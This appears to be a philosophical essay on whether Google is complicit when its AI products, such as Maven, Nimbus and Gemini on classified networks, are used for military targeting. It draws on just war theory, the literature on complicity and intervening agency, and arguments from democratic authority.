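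The philosopher Ned Dobos wants to abolish standing armies but is not a pacifist. One can be "anti-military, without being anti-war", he wrote on Oxford University Press's blog (2020). Fabre's reply to him describes his reasons. Training damages soldiers by teaching them not to recoil from killing. Armies sometimes seize power, and their existence may provoke the attack they are meant to deter. Well-meaning leaders also overestimate their chances of victory and their ability to limit casualties, and they blame enemy civilians too readily. Dobos concludes that we should assume any war we are tempted to fight is in some way unjust.

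Fabre agrees with that conclusion but defends standing armies. She accepts that, other things being equal, exposing people to wrongful harm is worse than failing to protect others from it, so if the two risks were equal, we should abolish the army. But she thinks they are seldom equal, because far more people might be left undefended than wrongly harmed. Her defence of armies therefore depends on the country, and it is weaker for one that often starts unjust wars.

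Another objection is to killing away from any battlefield. Outside war, almost everyone accepts that the police may shoot someone who is about to kill, but not a suspect who threatens nobody. Critics of targeted killing think governments evade this rule by treating suspects as enemy fighters, and this was part of the academics' complaint about Maven in 2018.

The American strikes on boats off Venezuela raise the same issue. The US government accuses the people on board of smuggling drugs and considers the strikes lawful. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner put the deaths at more than 150 in February 2026 and at 215 by 28 June. He believes that most of the dead were innocent fishermen. The objection would hold even if they were smugglers, because police may not kill people for smuggling. No evidence connects Google's AI with these strikes.

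The remaining worry is that faster targeting leads to more killing. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems favour quick action over deliberation, and that their users gradually lose the skill of moral judgement. The software can weigh only what someone has turned into data, so soldiers come to treat ethical questions as problems of speed and optimisation. Writing around 2020, she also stressed technical weaknesses, some of which newer systems have probably overcome. Her main argument does not depend on those weaknesses, because people have less reason to question a system that is usually right. But the argument is philosophical, and she did not test it on officers who choose targets.

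Speed can also change which targets an army attacks. When analysts can prepare only a few targets a day, commanders have to choose the most important. With software that prepares hundreds, they can also attack targets of little military value, where the same danger to civilians is harder to justify. Each strike might still look proportionate to the officer who approves it, even if the whole campaign is not.

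### Ninety-five justified strikes and five wrongful ones

A supplier usually signs a contract before anyone knows which operations will follow, so it has to judge many of them at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is considering selling targeting software to an army that will use it for 100 strikes. Ninety-five will be justified and will save four people each. The other five will be wrong, because officers will rely on old intelligence without checking it, and will kill eight civilians each. The company could instead insist on a second check before each strike, which would make the army miss some opportunities but prevent most of the mistakes. If the company refuses to sell, the army will fight on with worse tools.

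| The company's choice | Justified strikes | Wrongful strikes | People saved | Civilians wrongly killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without conditions | 95 | 5 | 380 | 40 |
| Sell with a compulsory second check | 90 | 1 | 360 | 8 |
| Refuse | 60 | 5 | 240 | 40 |

One way to decide is to weigh the expected good against the expected harm. Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". By that test the company may sell without conditions, since 380 is far more than 40. The test suits a supplier because it uses only what the company can estimate when it signs the contract.

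But a company passes the test as soon as the balance is good enough, so it may sell without conditions even though a second check would save almost as many people and kill a fifth as many civilians. The result also depends on whose deaths count. If each justified strike kills three enemy soldiers, that adds 285 deaths, which McMahan would leave out if the soldiers were liable to attack. Dill and Shue would count them almost fully, which makes about 325 deaths against 380 lives saved, hardly a substantial margin. The 40 civilians who are killed also gain nothing from the rescue of the 380.

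The alternative is to judge each wrong separately. A surgeon who saves 95 patients and operates drunk on five others has to answer for those five despite the 95 successes. On this approach, the company is complicit in five wrongful strikes. It isn't excused by not knowing which strikes would be wrongful, because it knew that some would be and roughly why.

An army is a single customer that can repeat its mistakes or correct them, so its supplier can learn from what it does. This distinguishes the supplier from a car-hire firm, which nobody calls complicit even though it knows that a few of its customers will use its cars for robberies. The firm serves thousands of unconnected people, so it learns nothing about the next customer from one robbery.

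A company can judge each wrong separately, but it runs into a problem if it concludes that it must never contribute to any wrong. Fabre argues that, by philosophers' own principles, no war is fully just or unjust, so no army could meet that standard. The company would have to refuse, and in the example its refusal would leave 140 more people to die without sparing any civilians. The standard leads to pacifism, even for someone who began by accepting that some wars are just.

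Lepora and Goodin avoid both results because they hold that a complicit act can still be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. The company would be complicit in the five wrongful strikes, and it would have to compare the sale with its other options. Since it could insist on a second check, it would be wrong to sell without one. If the army rejects the check, selling without conditions may be better than refusing to sell, but the company would still share responsibility for the 40 deaths.

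This is the most convincing of the three answers because it obliges a supplier to seek better terms before citing the benefits. It still has to be combined with Fabre's principle that harming people is worse than failing to protect them. Suppose that without the software the army could carry out only 20 strikes, one of them wrongful. The sale would then cause four more wrongful strikes and 32 more civilian deaths, and the company would need a much stronger reason than a small net gain in lives saved.

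### The customer's record and the supplier's way out

A company can estimate how many of its customer's strikes will be wrongful only from what the customer has done before. If an army investigates its mistakes, publishes the results and changes its procedures, a supplier has some reason to expect fewer wrongful strikes. The supplier has much less reason to expect this if the army can't say whether it used AI in a particular strike, as US Central Command could not after the death in al-Qaim.

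It also matters whether the wrongs are mistakes or policy. The school strike in Minab seems to have been a mistake, and a supplier could reasonably hope that better procedures would prevent another. The boat strikes are deliberate. If they are wrong, a supplier can't expect the government to correct them, because the government doesn't think they are wrong. The remedy is then to exclude that use from the contract or, if the customer won't agree, to refuse the sale. Both the boat strikes and the Minab strike were publicly known before Google signed its classified deal in April 2026.

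The extreme case is a customer that routinely commits abuses. Fabre considers it plainly wrong to sell arms to a dictatorship with a record of atrocities against its own people, and thinks that citizens who fail to oppose such a sale may later owe the victims protection. With such a customer, the justified uses would be too few, or too closely tied to the abuse, to make the sale the lesser evil.

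A supplier that can withdraw doesn't have to accept all 100 strikes at the start, because it can stop after the first wrongful one if the army does nothing about it. A supplier that can't withdraw is committing to all of them, so it should demand a better record and stricter terms before it signs. Withdrawal is also less complete with software than with a service, since the customer may keep what it already has, as the Pentagon did with Google's Maven algorithms.

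The right to withdraw raises a further problem, similar to one Fabre describes for governments at war. Suppose leaders would accept 15,000 deaths to win a war, have already lost 10,000 soldiers, and would have to lose another 8,000 to win. Continuing is acceptable if they consider only the 8,000 future deaths, but not if they also count past deaths, which bring the total to 18,000. Fabre leaves open whether they should count the past deaths.

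A supplier faces the same choice whenever its contract comes up for renewal. Suppose it agreed to the sale expecting five wrongful strikes in 100, and five happened in the first 50. The army now predicts three in the next 50. If the supplier looks only ahead, it could accept three, since it was willing to accept five. But wrongful strikes have happened at twice the rate first forecast, so the supplier has little reason to believe the new forecast. Past wrongs matter at least as evidence of what will happen next, whether or not they should also be added to the total.

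A long contract makes this question more pressing. Project Nimbus, which may last up to 23 years, began two and a half years before the war in Gaza. Nobody could have estimated in 2021 how the Israeli army would fight that war, so Google needed terms that would let it reconsider once the war began.

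## Does it matter that the same tools have civilian uses?

A company that sells general-purpose technology can defend itself without arguing about just wars. It can compare itself to a seller of electricity or bread. Soldiers use both, and nobody calls a bakery complicit in a massacre because the killers ate its bread. Google defended the classified deal in a similar way, stressing that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models, not developing custom ones.

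### Dual-use technology and electricity

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. Fireworks, combustion engines and lasers all moved from civilian life into war. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that AI differs from these because it improves other technologies as well as adding abilities of its own. AI can help design a better missile, combine data from several sensors and coordinate an attack, whereas flight technology only lets the missile fly. The paper therefore calls AI "omni-use".

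Civilian AI may also need little work before an army can use it. Palantir's demonstration video for its military AI platform shows a 20-billion-parameter language model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. Palantir tuned the model, linked it to live battlefield data and had it propose courses of action. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for such uses.

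Their comparison leaves out electricity, which also improves nearly every other technology. A better reason for treating AI differently is that it can draw up a list of targets, while electricity only powers the computer on which an officer reads the list. If the reports about Minab are right, Maven recommended a school as a target, and a power company could not have contributed to the mistake in that way.

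Electricity companies also usually have to serve everyone in their area on published terms. Google negotiates with the Pentagon separately and has turned down military work, as when it left the drone-swarm contest. The comparison fits better when an officer uses the public version of Gemini to tidy up a memo, because Google then gives the officer the same service it gives millions of other people.

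### Are tools morally neutral?

Many people who make the comparison with electricity also accept the neutrality thesis, the view that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves and that only their uses deserve moral judgement. In the best version of this view, tools do have effects and make some acts easier, but the user decides whether a hammer builds a shelter or cracks a skull, so the user deserves the praise or blame. This explains why we don't condemn the makers of kitchen knives, and it means inventors don't have to answer for uses that nobody could control.

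One objection to the claim that tools are neutral is that makers design them for particular purposes, so some tools favour harmful uses far more than others. You could use a cluster bomb for something else, but it is designed as a weapon. The claim is convincing for hammers but less so for tools with narrower purposes. A general language model is much closer to a hammer than to a cluster bomb. Google's Maven software was somewhere in between. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage could also help rescuers after a flood, but Google was adapting it for military analysts.

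A more serious objection for Google is that even if a tool is neutral, selling it is an act, in which the seller chooses the buyer, the timing and the terms. It is wrong to sell a hammer to a man who has just said he will kill his neighbour, even though his hammer is identical to the others on the shelf. Google could therefore accept the neutrality thesis and still have to defend its contracts.

Trusilo and Danks base a supplier's responsibility on what it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it intended the result. Suppose someone has built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in 50.17 seconds. If you don't know about the machine, you are not to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Since armies plainly want AI, its developers can foresee military use and so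 bear some responsibility for it, even if they wanted only civilian customers. Developers can reduce or remove that responsibility by taking precautions.

Foreseeability alone is too broad a test for blame, however. Reagle observes in *Digital complicity* that a hammer's makers may never have imagined people opening bottles with the claw, but they might well expect someone to use a hammer as a weapon. We still don't blame them. Trusilo and Danks also make the hammer comparison, but they don't define "reasonably foreseeable" precisely enough to explain why the hammer maker isn't to blame.

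A hammer maker probably isn't complicit in attacks made with its hammers, because it can't tell attackers from carpenters and couldn't make hammers safe without making them useless. Google, by contrast, knows that its customer is the Pentagon and that the Pentagon fights wars, and it could exclude particular uses in the contract, as Anthropic tried to do.

### Guns and food

The comparison with bread has a counterpart in the ethics of war, where some writers divide the civilians who supply an army according to what they supply. Soldiers need weapons because they are fighters, but they need food and medical care because they are human beings. On this "functionalist" view, an enemy may attack the people who make the weapons but not the people who grow the food. *May the Well-Being of Non-Combatants*, a paper on military ethics, accordingly groups munitions workers and "programmers of weapons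 systems" with combatants. It leaves farmers, firefighters and makers of military uniforms among the civilians whom an enemy may not attack.

The distinction between supplying an army with weapons and supplying it with food would help Google if Gemini counted as more like food. But Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, rejects the distinction because an army can't fight without food, shelter and medical care any more than it can without weapons. She thinks what matters is how far a particular civilian is causally and morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that each person's contribution has to be significant enough on its own.

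Her examples, which Beebee and Kaiserman quote, don't separate people who supply weapons from people who supply food or clothing. People who tighten screws on tank engines, adjust food-packaging machines or design a tiny part of a gun contribute too little. Someone who drives a truckload of munitions or protective clothing to the troops might contribute enough. She also mentions the person in charge of negotiating a factory's sales contracts with the army.

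Beebee and Kaiserman agree that the functionalist line fails, but they also doubt that Fabre's examples are reliable. Tightening a screw on a tank usually contributes little, because someone else would have done it and inspectors would check it. But the contribution might be very large if only one specialist could do the job, the tank would not work without it, and the specialist noticed the loose screw by chance after several inspections had missed it. The same would be true of an engineer who fixed the one fault that made a targeting system unusable.

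### The difference between attack and blame

This debate concerns whom soldiers may kill, which is a separate question from whom we may blame. Frowe and Renzo's *Introduction* to a symposium on causation and war describes the standard view of liability to attack, on which a person loses the right not to be harmed if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others. International law is much more protective. Bazargan points out that it forbids attacks on civilian scientists and engineers even when their work substantially helps a war. Complicity would therefore not make Google's engineers lawful targets.

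Deserving blame requires much less responsibility than being liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moderate position on which the threshold of responsibility for liability to be killed must be high, so that most civilians in most wars fall below it. Someone far below that threshold can still have done wrong. If you lend your car to a friend who you know is planning a robbery, you deserve blame, but it would be wrong to kill you for it.

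Killing in defence must also help to avert a threat, whereas we can blame people long after the harm is done. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine a man who carelessly starts a forest fire with a cigarette. Firefighters put it out, but lightning later starts another fire that threatens someone's life. The man is not liable to be harmed to save that person, because he didn't cause the second fire, but he is still to blame for his carelessness.

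Much of Fabre's argument still applies to blame. If supplying food can contribute significantly to an unjust war, then a company may contribute to one even if its product is general-purpose. Fabre wrote in November 2024 that Britain was "contributing to the deaths of thousands of people" through its military assistance to Ukraine and Israel, although it had sent no troops. Her example of the contract negotiator suggests that the executives who agreed to the Pentagon's terms probably bear more responsibility than an engineer who improved Gemini's grammar.

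The functionalist distinction may still matter to how a sale can be justified. A baker who feeds soldiers can say that hungry people are entitled to eat, whatever war they are fighting, and a medical supplier can say something similar. Google can't say this about object detection or a language model, which soldiers don't need as human beings. It would have to justify such a sale by what the army does with the product.

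According to Bazargan, Fabre's article gives a second reason why civilians who contribute to a war usually remain immune from attack. Most wars have both just and unjust aims, and civilians typically can't know which their work will serve. Such ignorance would also reduce a supplier's blame, provided the supplier could neither have found out nor limited how its products were used.

### How closely Google worked with the military

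The same company can sell an army an existing product or build one specifically for it. The table lists suppliers from least to most closely involved with the military customer and shows roughly where Google's work belongs.

| What the company supplies | What it does for the army | What it is likely to know | Google's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Nothing beyond publishing it | Often not even who uses it | TensorFlow, as published |
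| A standard cloud service | Sells it the same service as other customers | Who the customer is | Most of Nimbus, on Google's description |
| A service configured for a military customer | Adapts access, settings or support | The customer's general needs | Gemini on classified networks; some Nimbus work |
| A model trained for a military task | Builds the product around that task | The task and how analysts do it | Maven, from 2017 |
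| A weapon | Makes the thing that kills | That the army may kill with it | None known |

Maven belongs in the fourth row, one step short of a weapon. Google's engineers fitted the software to the analysts' work, but people still decided what each flagged object was and whether to attack it. If Google had only published TensorFlow and the Pentagon had built its own detector with it, Google would have been about as involved as the publisher of a programming textbook.

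Nimbus is harder to place because it offers many services and the public knows little about which ones the army chose. Renting storage to a ministry is standard supply. Consulting for the defence ministry, which Google would charge for under a draft contract that TIME saw, would go further. So would employees' efforts to meet the ministry's requests for more AI, since both would help a particular military customer during a war. Nimbus as a whole therefore belongs between the standard service and the configured one.

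The classified Gemini deal seems to go beyond standard supply, even though Google developed the model for the general public and for businesses. Google agreed to provide it on networks that the Pentagon uses for mission planning and targeting, and must adjust its safety settings if they prevent a lawful use that the government wants, which an ordinary subscriber can't demand. The 2025 agreement to build prototypes for the Pentagon's AI office is even closer to custom military work, because the military could share operational threats and plans to guide development. If Google trained any of those prototypes for a targeting task, that work would be comparable to its work on Maven. The public contract papers don't show whether it did.

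### Why custom work adds more than contribution

A supplier that builds something for an army usually contributes more to what the army does with it than one that sells a general-purpose product, because the product fits the task better and fewer steps remain between sale and use. The supplier also knows more about the intended use. Google could not have worked on detecting vehicles in drone video without knowing that the military wanted to find vehicles.

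Under Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame, set out earlier, these increases multiply each other. Suppose a customer commits a wrong with a badness of 10. A standard supplier has a responsibility of 0.4, because it knew little, and a contribution of 0.1, so its blame is 0.4 × 10 × 0.1, or 0.4. A custom supplier knew twice as much and contributed three times as much, so its blame is 0.8 × 10 × 0.3, or 2.4, six times as high. The figures are invented, but they show how a fairly modest change in the work can make a large moral difference.

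Custom work also gives the supplier and the customer a common purpose, but this adds to the supplier's blame only if the purpose is wrongful. Google would be more to blame if the academics who wrote to it in 2018 were right that Maven served an unlawful policy of targeted killing, and if Google had adopted that aim, but nobody has shown that Google adopted it.

Close involvement with an army does not by itself make a supplier blameworthy. A maker of interceptor missiles may do nothing wrong, while a company that rents ordinary servers to a secret police force may be seriously complicit. Suppliers of the same tool can also differ in how closely they are involved. EleutherAI published a language model for anyone to use, and Palantir adapted it for war, so Palantir was far more involved.

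A supplier also has a stronger reason to set limits on a general-purpose product. A language model's design restricts what an army can do with it much less than a radar's does, so most of the restrictions have to come from the contract and the safety settings. By accepting "any lawful government purpose", Google gave up much of its ability to limit how Gemini is used. Gemini's civilian uses are a good reason to let Google sell it widely, but they don't justify selling it to an army without enforceable limits.

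### What Trusilo and Danks ask of developers

Trusilo and Danks are more specific than most writers about what developers of civilian AI should do. They think developers must prepare for four foreseeable outcomes.

1. **Fighting.** A cheap commercial drone with civilian image-recognition software can find a target for another drone to strike.
2. **Support.** Armies will use civilian AI to sort through phone data and video, manage supplies and staff, and produce propaganda.
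3. **Effects on the laws of war.** These laws depend on telling civilian objects from military ones. If an army relies on a commercial AI system, the system may become a lawful target.
4. **Conflict short of war.** States and armed groups may use AI for disinformation or covert attacks. Researchers at a drug-discovery company showed in 2022 how easily such misuse could begin, when their own model designed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

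They then ask developers to do three things. The first is to test their systems with panels of experts and non-experts, such as experienced commanders and college students, to find out how much the AI helps each group plan an attack. The second is to put hidden watermarks in a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused model to its maker. The third is to monitor for military misuse and report it to a government-led clearing house.

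In Trusilo and Danks's example, activists discover that someone is using an AI system to discredit an election and report this to the clearing house. A company recognises its watermark in the material, restricts access to the model or changes it, and adds the case to its future tests. Trusilo and Danks thought these steps were technically feasible but were less hopeful about the politics. They knew of no model weights that carried the kind of watermark they wanted.

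The proposal doesn't fit Google's military contracts well, because it concerns "bad actors" who misuse civilian products. Trusilo and Danks exclude systems designed explicitly for security purposes. Yet they cite Google's work on Maven as an example of civilian AI that needed little or no modification, which is hard to reconcile with the months Google's engineers spent adapting it. Gemini fits neither category, because Google designed it for general use and then deliberately sold it to the military.

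Their remedies also depend on a government that wants to stop the misuse. A clearing house run by the US government would be a poor place to report a wrongful American strike, and watermarks would help Google little if it could not inspect the classified outputs. So their claim that precautions can eliminate a developer's responsibility does not extend to harm done by the government itself.

Testing is the most useful of the three for Google because it can take place before a sale. But the Pentagon already employs experts, so the main danger is that they will trust a wrong answer, which a test of how much the model helps amateurs would not detect. Google could instead give officers target files containing outdated records and compare how many errors they catch with and without Gemini. If they caught fewer with Gemini, Google would have a specific reason to exclude target selection from the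 contract.

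## Does responsibility pass to the government that uses the tool?

Google can admit that a language model is not like bread and still say that the Pentagon decides how to use it. The officer who orders a strike acts freely, with lawyers and superiors to consult, and nobody from Google takes part. That alone doesn't answer the charge, because complicity always concerns a wrong that someone else commits. A person who lends a burglar a ladder isn't cleared just because the burglar committed the crime. Google's defenders must argue that the user's free choice cancels the responsibility of everyone who helped.

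### The intervening agent

An intervening agent is a person whose free choice comes between someone else's contribution and the harm. In English and American law, such a choice often relieves the earlier contributor of responsibility for the result. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the classic statement of this rule by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The second person's intervention must be "free, deliberate and informed", and that person must intend the harm or recklessly risk it, and must not be acting in concert with the first.

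These conditions limit how much the rule could help a supplier. Suppose a language model summarises an old file and wrongly describes a school as a barracks, and an officer who reasonably trusts the summary orders a strike. The officer's choice was not informed, so the rule does not protect the supplier. It protects a supplier best when the customer kills civilians deliberately and knowing all the facts. That would be odd as a moral rule, since a supplier would bear less responsibility for selling to a murderous army than to a careless one. Even in law, the rule settles only who caused the harm, and courts have separate rules for accomplices.

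Philosophers and lawyers have struggled to explain why a user's free choice should break the moral connection between the supplier and the harm. Sanford Kadish, a criminal-law scholar, called the source of this view "a bit mysterious", and Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, describes it as "an intuition in search of a foundation". Bazargan-Forward keeps part of the intuition by arguing that the user usually does the greater wrong. If lending your car to a friend makes an illegal street race 50 percentage points more likely, and such a race has a 10% chance of injuring a pedestrian, you add a 5% risk of injury and your friend, by racing, adds a 10% risk.

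He adds a second reason, using the case of a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer. A vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks someone's property. The vandal wrongs the owner, and also wrongs the worker by making his mistake part of a crime he would never have wanted. The vandal has therefore committed two wrongs and the worker one, but the worker's wrong does not disappear. If the vandal escapes, the owner may demand compensation from the worker.

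Google says it opposes domestic mass surveillance. If the Pentagon used Gemini for this, it would wrong the people it watched, and on Bazargan-Forward's argument it might wrong Google too. But Google's complaint would be against the Pentagon, and it would not excuse Google to the people under surveillance. The complaint would also be weak, since Google agreed to a contract for any lawful use.

### Whom a victim may attack

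In *Justifying Harm* (2011), the philosopher David Rodin applied the idea of the intervening agent to the narrower question of whom a victim may harm in self-defence. In his example, a knife maker makes a knife that someone else uses to threaten a life. Most people think the victim may not kill the knife maker, even if that is the only way to stop the attack. Rodin suggests that when several people share responsibility for a threat, the victim should by default direct force at the person whose action is closest to the threat.

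Rodin allows exceptions. In war, soldiers may attack anyone in the enemy's chain of command, and any member of a criminal conspiracy may be a legitimate target. The cutler also loses his protection if he makes a special blade to pierce a particular victim's protective clothing. In each case the people involved intend the harm.

Rodin's principle can't show that suppliers are blameless, because he accepts that someone further removed from an attack may be more responsible for it than the attacker. He imagines a health minister whose fraud bankrupts the hospitals, forcing one to release a dangerous psychopath. In his view, a victim may kill the psychopath in self-defence but not the minister, although the minister bears more responsibility for the danger.

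Even as a rule about self-defence, the principle is disputed. Kelly's *The Dissipation of Liability* describes a case by the philosopher Helen Frowe in which a villain provokes one person into attacking another. Frowe finds it hard to believe that the villain should be safer than the attacker. Kelly tries to defend the principle by arguing that soldiers volunteer to bear the risk for civilians. Frowe had already doubted this, arguing that people who pose an unjust threat can't decide among themselves whom their victim may resist.

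Her point also applies to blame. Google and the Pentagon can agree by contract who will pay for damage or defend a lawsuit. But the people harmed by a strike did not sign the contract, so it can't stop them from blaming both Google and the Pentagon.

### Can two people be fully to blame for one killing?

The philosopher Olle Blomberg denies that a free choice breaks the moral connection in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (2023). He compares two cases, using characters from the television series *The Wire*. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells a robber, Omar, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides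 to kill Mouzone.

Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. Each time he does something he directly controls, moving a finger or his lips, in order to bring about Mouzone's death, and the death follows in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. Omar, unlike a gun, is also fully to blame, but this does not reduce Stringer's blame.

One objection is that people are less predictable than bullets. Omar might have spotted a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg replies that this matters only if it reduces what Stringer can foresee, and someone who knows Omar well may predict his revenge better than a poor marksman can predict his own shot. Agreements and chains of command also make other people's behaviour easier to predict. Armies train people to carry out orders, so a supplier of targeting software can be fairly sure that strikes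 will follow, though it is much harder for the supplier to predict which will be wrongful.

Unlike Google, Stringer wants the victim dead. Blomberg thinks people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can share responsibility for it, but are less than fully to blame. So on his argument, Google can't excuse itself by saying that an officer made a free choice, and its blame depends on what it could foresee and whether it took reasonable care.

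Blomberg also assumes that we can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers think we are responsible only for what we directly control. They would not blame Google for the officer's strike, but they could still blame it for deciding to sell, even if no harm resulted.

Blomberg accepts that the legal rule may be good policy, because courts judging after the fact seldom know what the first person foresaw. That reason is weaker for a large company, because its contracts, emails and internal reviews may show what it foresaw.

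### Blame is not a fixed sum

People who blame the user often assume that any blame the user bears must be subtracted from the supplier's. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that a later, fully informed wrongdoer "replaces" the first as the responsible actor, as if only one could be responsible. Blomberg calls this assumption the "pie-model" of blame and rejects it, as several philosophers had before him.

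If a night watchman takes a bribe to leave a warehouse unlocked, he does the same thing for the same reason whether one thief empties it or ten. It would be strange if he were less guilty because more people were guilty with him. German law can already hold two people fully responsible for the same crime in some cases. If one person tricks another into killing a particular victim, a court can convict both as perpetrators of the murder.

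The idea of dividing responsibility probably comes from compensation, which, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If a strike wrongly destroys a house worth $100,000, the owner should receive $100,000, so every dollar the army pays reduces what others owe.

Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame gives the same result, because it calculates each party's blame without considering how much anyone else deserves. Suppose a wrong has a badness of 10. An officer with a responsibility of 1 and a contribution of 0.8 has a blame of 8, and a supplier with a responsibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.1 has a blame of 0.5. If the officer turns out to have acted under a threat, which halves the officer's responsibility, the officer's blame falls to 4 and the supplier's stays at 0.5.

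The officer's freedom can still reduce the supplier's blame, because each decision between the sale and the strike makes the supplier's contribution less direct, and the officer may have had other ways to reach the same result. Google could reasonably argue on these grounds that it contributed little, but the fact that someone else chose the target doesn't mean it contributed nothing.

### How much does the human decide?

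Companies and armies often defend military AI by saying that a human makes the decision, as Google did over Maven. The defence is sound if the person examines the evidence and could reach a different conclusion. It weakens as software determines more of what the person sees and as the person has less time to examine it.

Suppose a program scans 10,000 vehicles in a day's drone footage, flags 50 as possible targets and ranks them. An officer examines the first 20 and approves 15. The officer made a decision about each of 20 vehicles, but the program's selection and ranking determined which 9,980 the officer never considered. The program may also have labelled each of the 20. If a program like this mislabels a building and the image shows only a roof and a wall, the officer can't discover the mistake without consulting another source.

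Checking evidence takes time. The intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, could have processed 180 people in an hour, compared with six at ten minutes each. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a file is incomplete, but not to find out whether its evidence is true.

A language model raises the same problem even if it never proposes a target. Suppose Gemini condenses 200 pages of intelligence into one and leaves out a note that families have moved into the building. The officer decides freely, but relies on that page. The Pentagon chose the files and the question, and Google trained the model that left out the note.

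Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, discusses the worry that operators will lack any practical ability to intervene. He replies that a commander can exercise control without approving each strike, by deciding beforehand what kinds of target a system may engage, where and under what limits. If the system stays within those limits, the commander has delegated the execution but remains responsible. This is a good reply, but it makes the earlier decisions more important, and suppliers take part in some of them. For example, a supplier that sets how confident a program must be before it flags a truck helps decide which trucks an officer sees.

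A person can also have the necessary information and not use it, as when officers reportedly passed over the software's warnings before the Minab strike. If so, people could have prevented the strike, and those who demanded speed made them less likely to do so.

Human review protects a supplier from blame only as far as the reviewers have the evidence, time and permission to say no. The Pentagon controls most of these conditions. Google can't truthfully defend itself by pointing to human oversight unless it has some way of knowing that the oversight works.

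### How blaming the machine protects commanders

Filler is more worried about commanders who use AI to avoid blame than about suppliers who do. He calls this a "moral car wash". Layers of computation, confidence scores and procedure separate the leader from the killing, so the leader feels that the system authorised it. Senior officers can then say they knew too little or lacked control, and the blame falls on the operators below them.

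Filler compares a commander who uses AI to a ship's captain. Under US Navy regulations, the captain answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler likens trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report. He also thinks AI can make it easier to hold commanders to account, because a system can record what information it used and which options someone rejected. Such a record would help only if the military keeps it, and Central Command's answers about the strike in al-Qaim suggest it may not.

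After Minab, one headline blamed only the AI, although officials had named other causes. People at the Pentagon were responsible for the staffing, the intelligence and the pace of the campaign. Nobody can discipline an algorithm, so blaming it does the Pentagon little harm. Blaming Google for a strike that used its software could help commanders even more, since many people readily think badly of a rich technology company.

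The company blames the officer, the commander blames the machine, and each concludes that they are not to blame. Both evasions assume that the more one party is to blame, the less the other is. Either may have an excuse, but it has to come from their own conduct. An officer has an excuse if he had no reason to doubt the software and no chance to check it, whether or not the company that made it was careless.

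### The argument from democratic authority

A more serious defence is that an elected government should decide how a country uses force. It answers for its wars to voters, courts and a legislature, while Google's executives answer mainly to shareholders. If they withhold a tool because they disagree with a war, they substitute their private judgement for the public's. On this view, Google should supply what the law allows, and the government should both decide how the tool is used and take responsibility for that use.

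David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, gives the best support for the idea that responsibility passes to the government, though he writes about soldiers. *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) begins with a jailer, Jason, who is guarding an embezzler sentenced to 20 years for stealing $1,000. Jason is sure that anything over five years is unjust, and he could easily let the man escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason should keep him locked up, because a fair trial has already dealt with the question and Jason's private opinion should not override it. Estlund argues that soldiers can similarly have a duty to fight in a war that is in fact unjust.

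This duty depends on how the government reached its decision. If citizens voted equally on whom to imprison, Jason would have no duty to jail the people chosen, because nobody would have tried to find out who was guilty. The decision to go to war needs something like a trial, with public debate open enough to make unjust wars less likely. Estlund lists signs that this is missing, including official deception, severe limits on debate and a political system biased towards those who want war. The mistake must also be honest.

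An order also loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just if the government were right about the facts, or if the government's view of the facts is wildly unreasonable. Estlund's example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If American leaders had honestly and not too unreasonably believed that Iraq was a serious threat, a soldier who knew better would still have had to fight. If their claim that Iraq was a threat was disingenuous, the soldier might have had a duty to refuse.

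The American boat strikes off Venezuela would fail this test if critics are right that smuggling never justifies killing. An order to strike could then be wrong even if the government's account of the facts were true, and the government's authority would not cover it.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends a more modest claim, that a soldier may sometimes permissibly obey a mistaken order to kill. He tests it under five conditions:

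1. The government has done all that anyone can expect to avoid an unjust war.
2. It has considered all the significant evidence and arguments that the soldier has.
3. It justifiably believes, and the soldier believes, that the enemy is in the wrong and part of a great threat.
4. Only killing many enemy soldiers can remove that threat.
5. Killing them would be permissible if the government were right about the war.

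Other philosophers think even this is too generous. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), a reply to Estlund and the philosopher Massimo Renzo, concludes that neither has shown that soldiers must obey orders to fight unjust wars. Renzo thinks soldiers do have a duty to obey, but that stronger duties can override it. In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) argues that a soldier who justifiably and confidently believes a war is unjust must disobey, unless something exceptional outweighs the wrong. He adds that soldiers must look harder for a mistake the more likely it is and the worse its results would be.

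### Does a soldier's duty extend to a company?

The Pentagon made Google an offer rather than giving it an order, so Google had no duty to obey before it signed. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* sets out some common reasons why volunteer soldiers should follow orders, including that they promised to. Google had made no promise to supply Gemini for classified work. The other main reason is that armies and democratic decisions would fail if every soldier chose which orders to follow. That reason has some force for a company in the middle of an operation, but very little for one deciding whether to bid.

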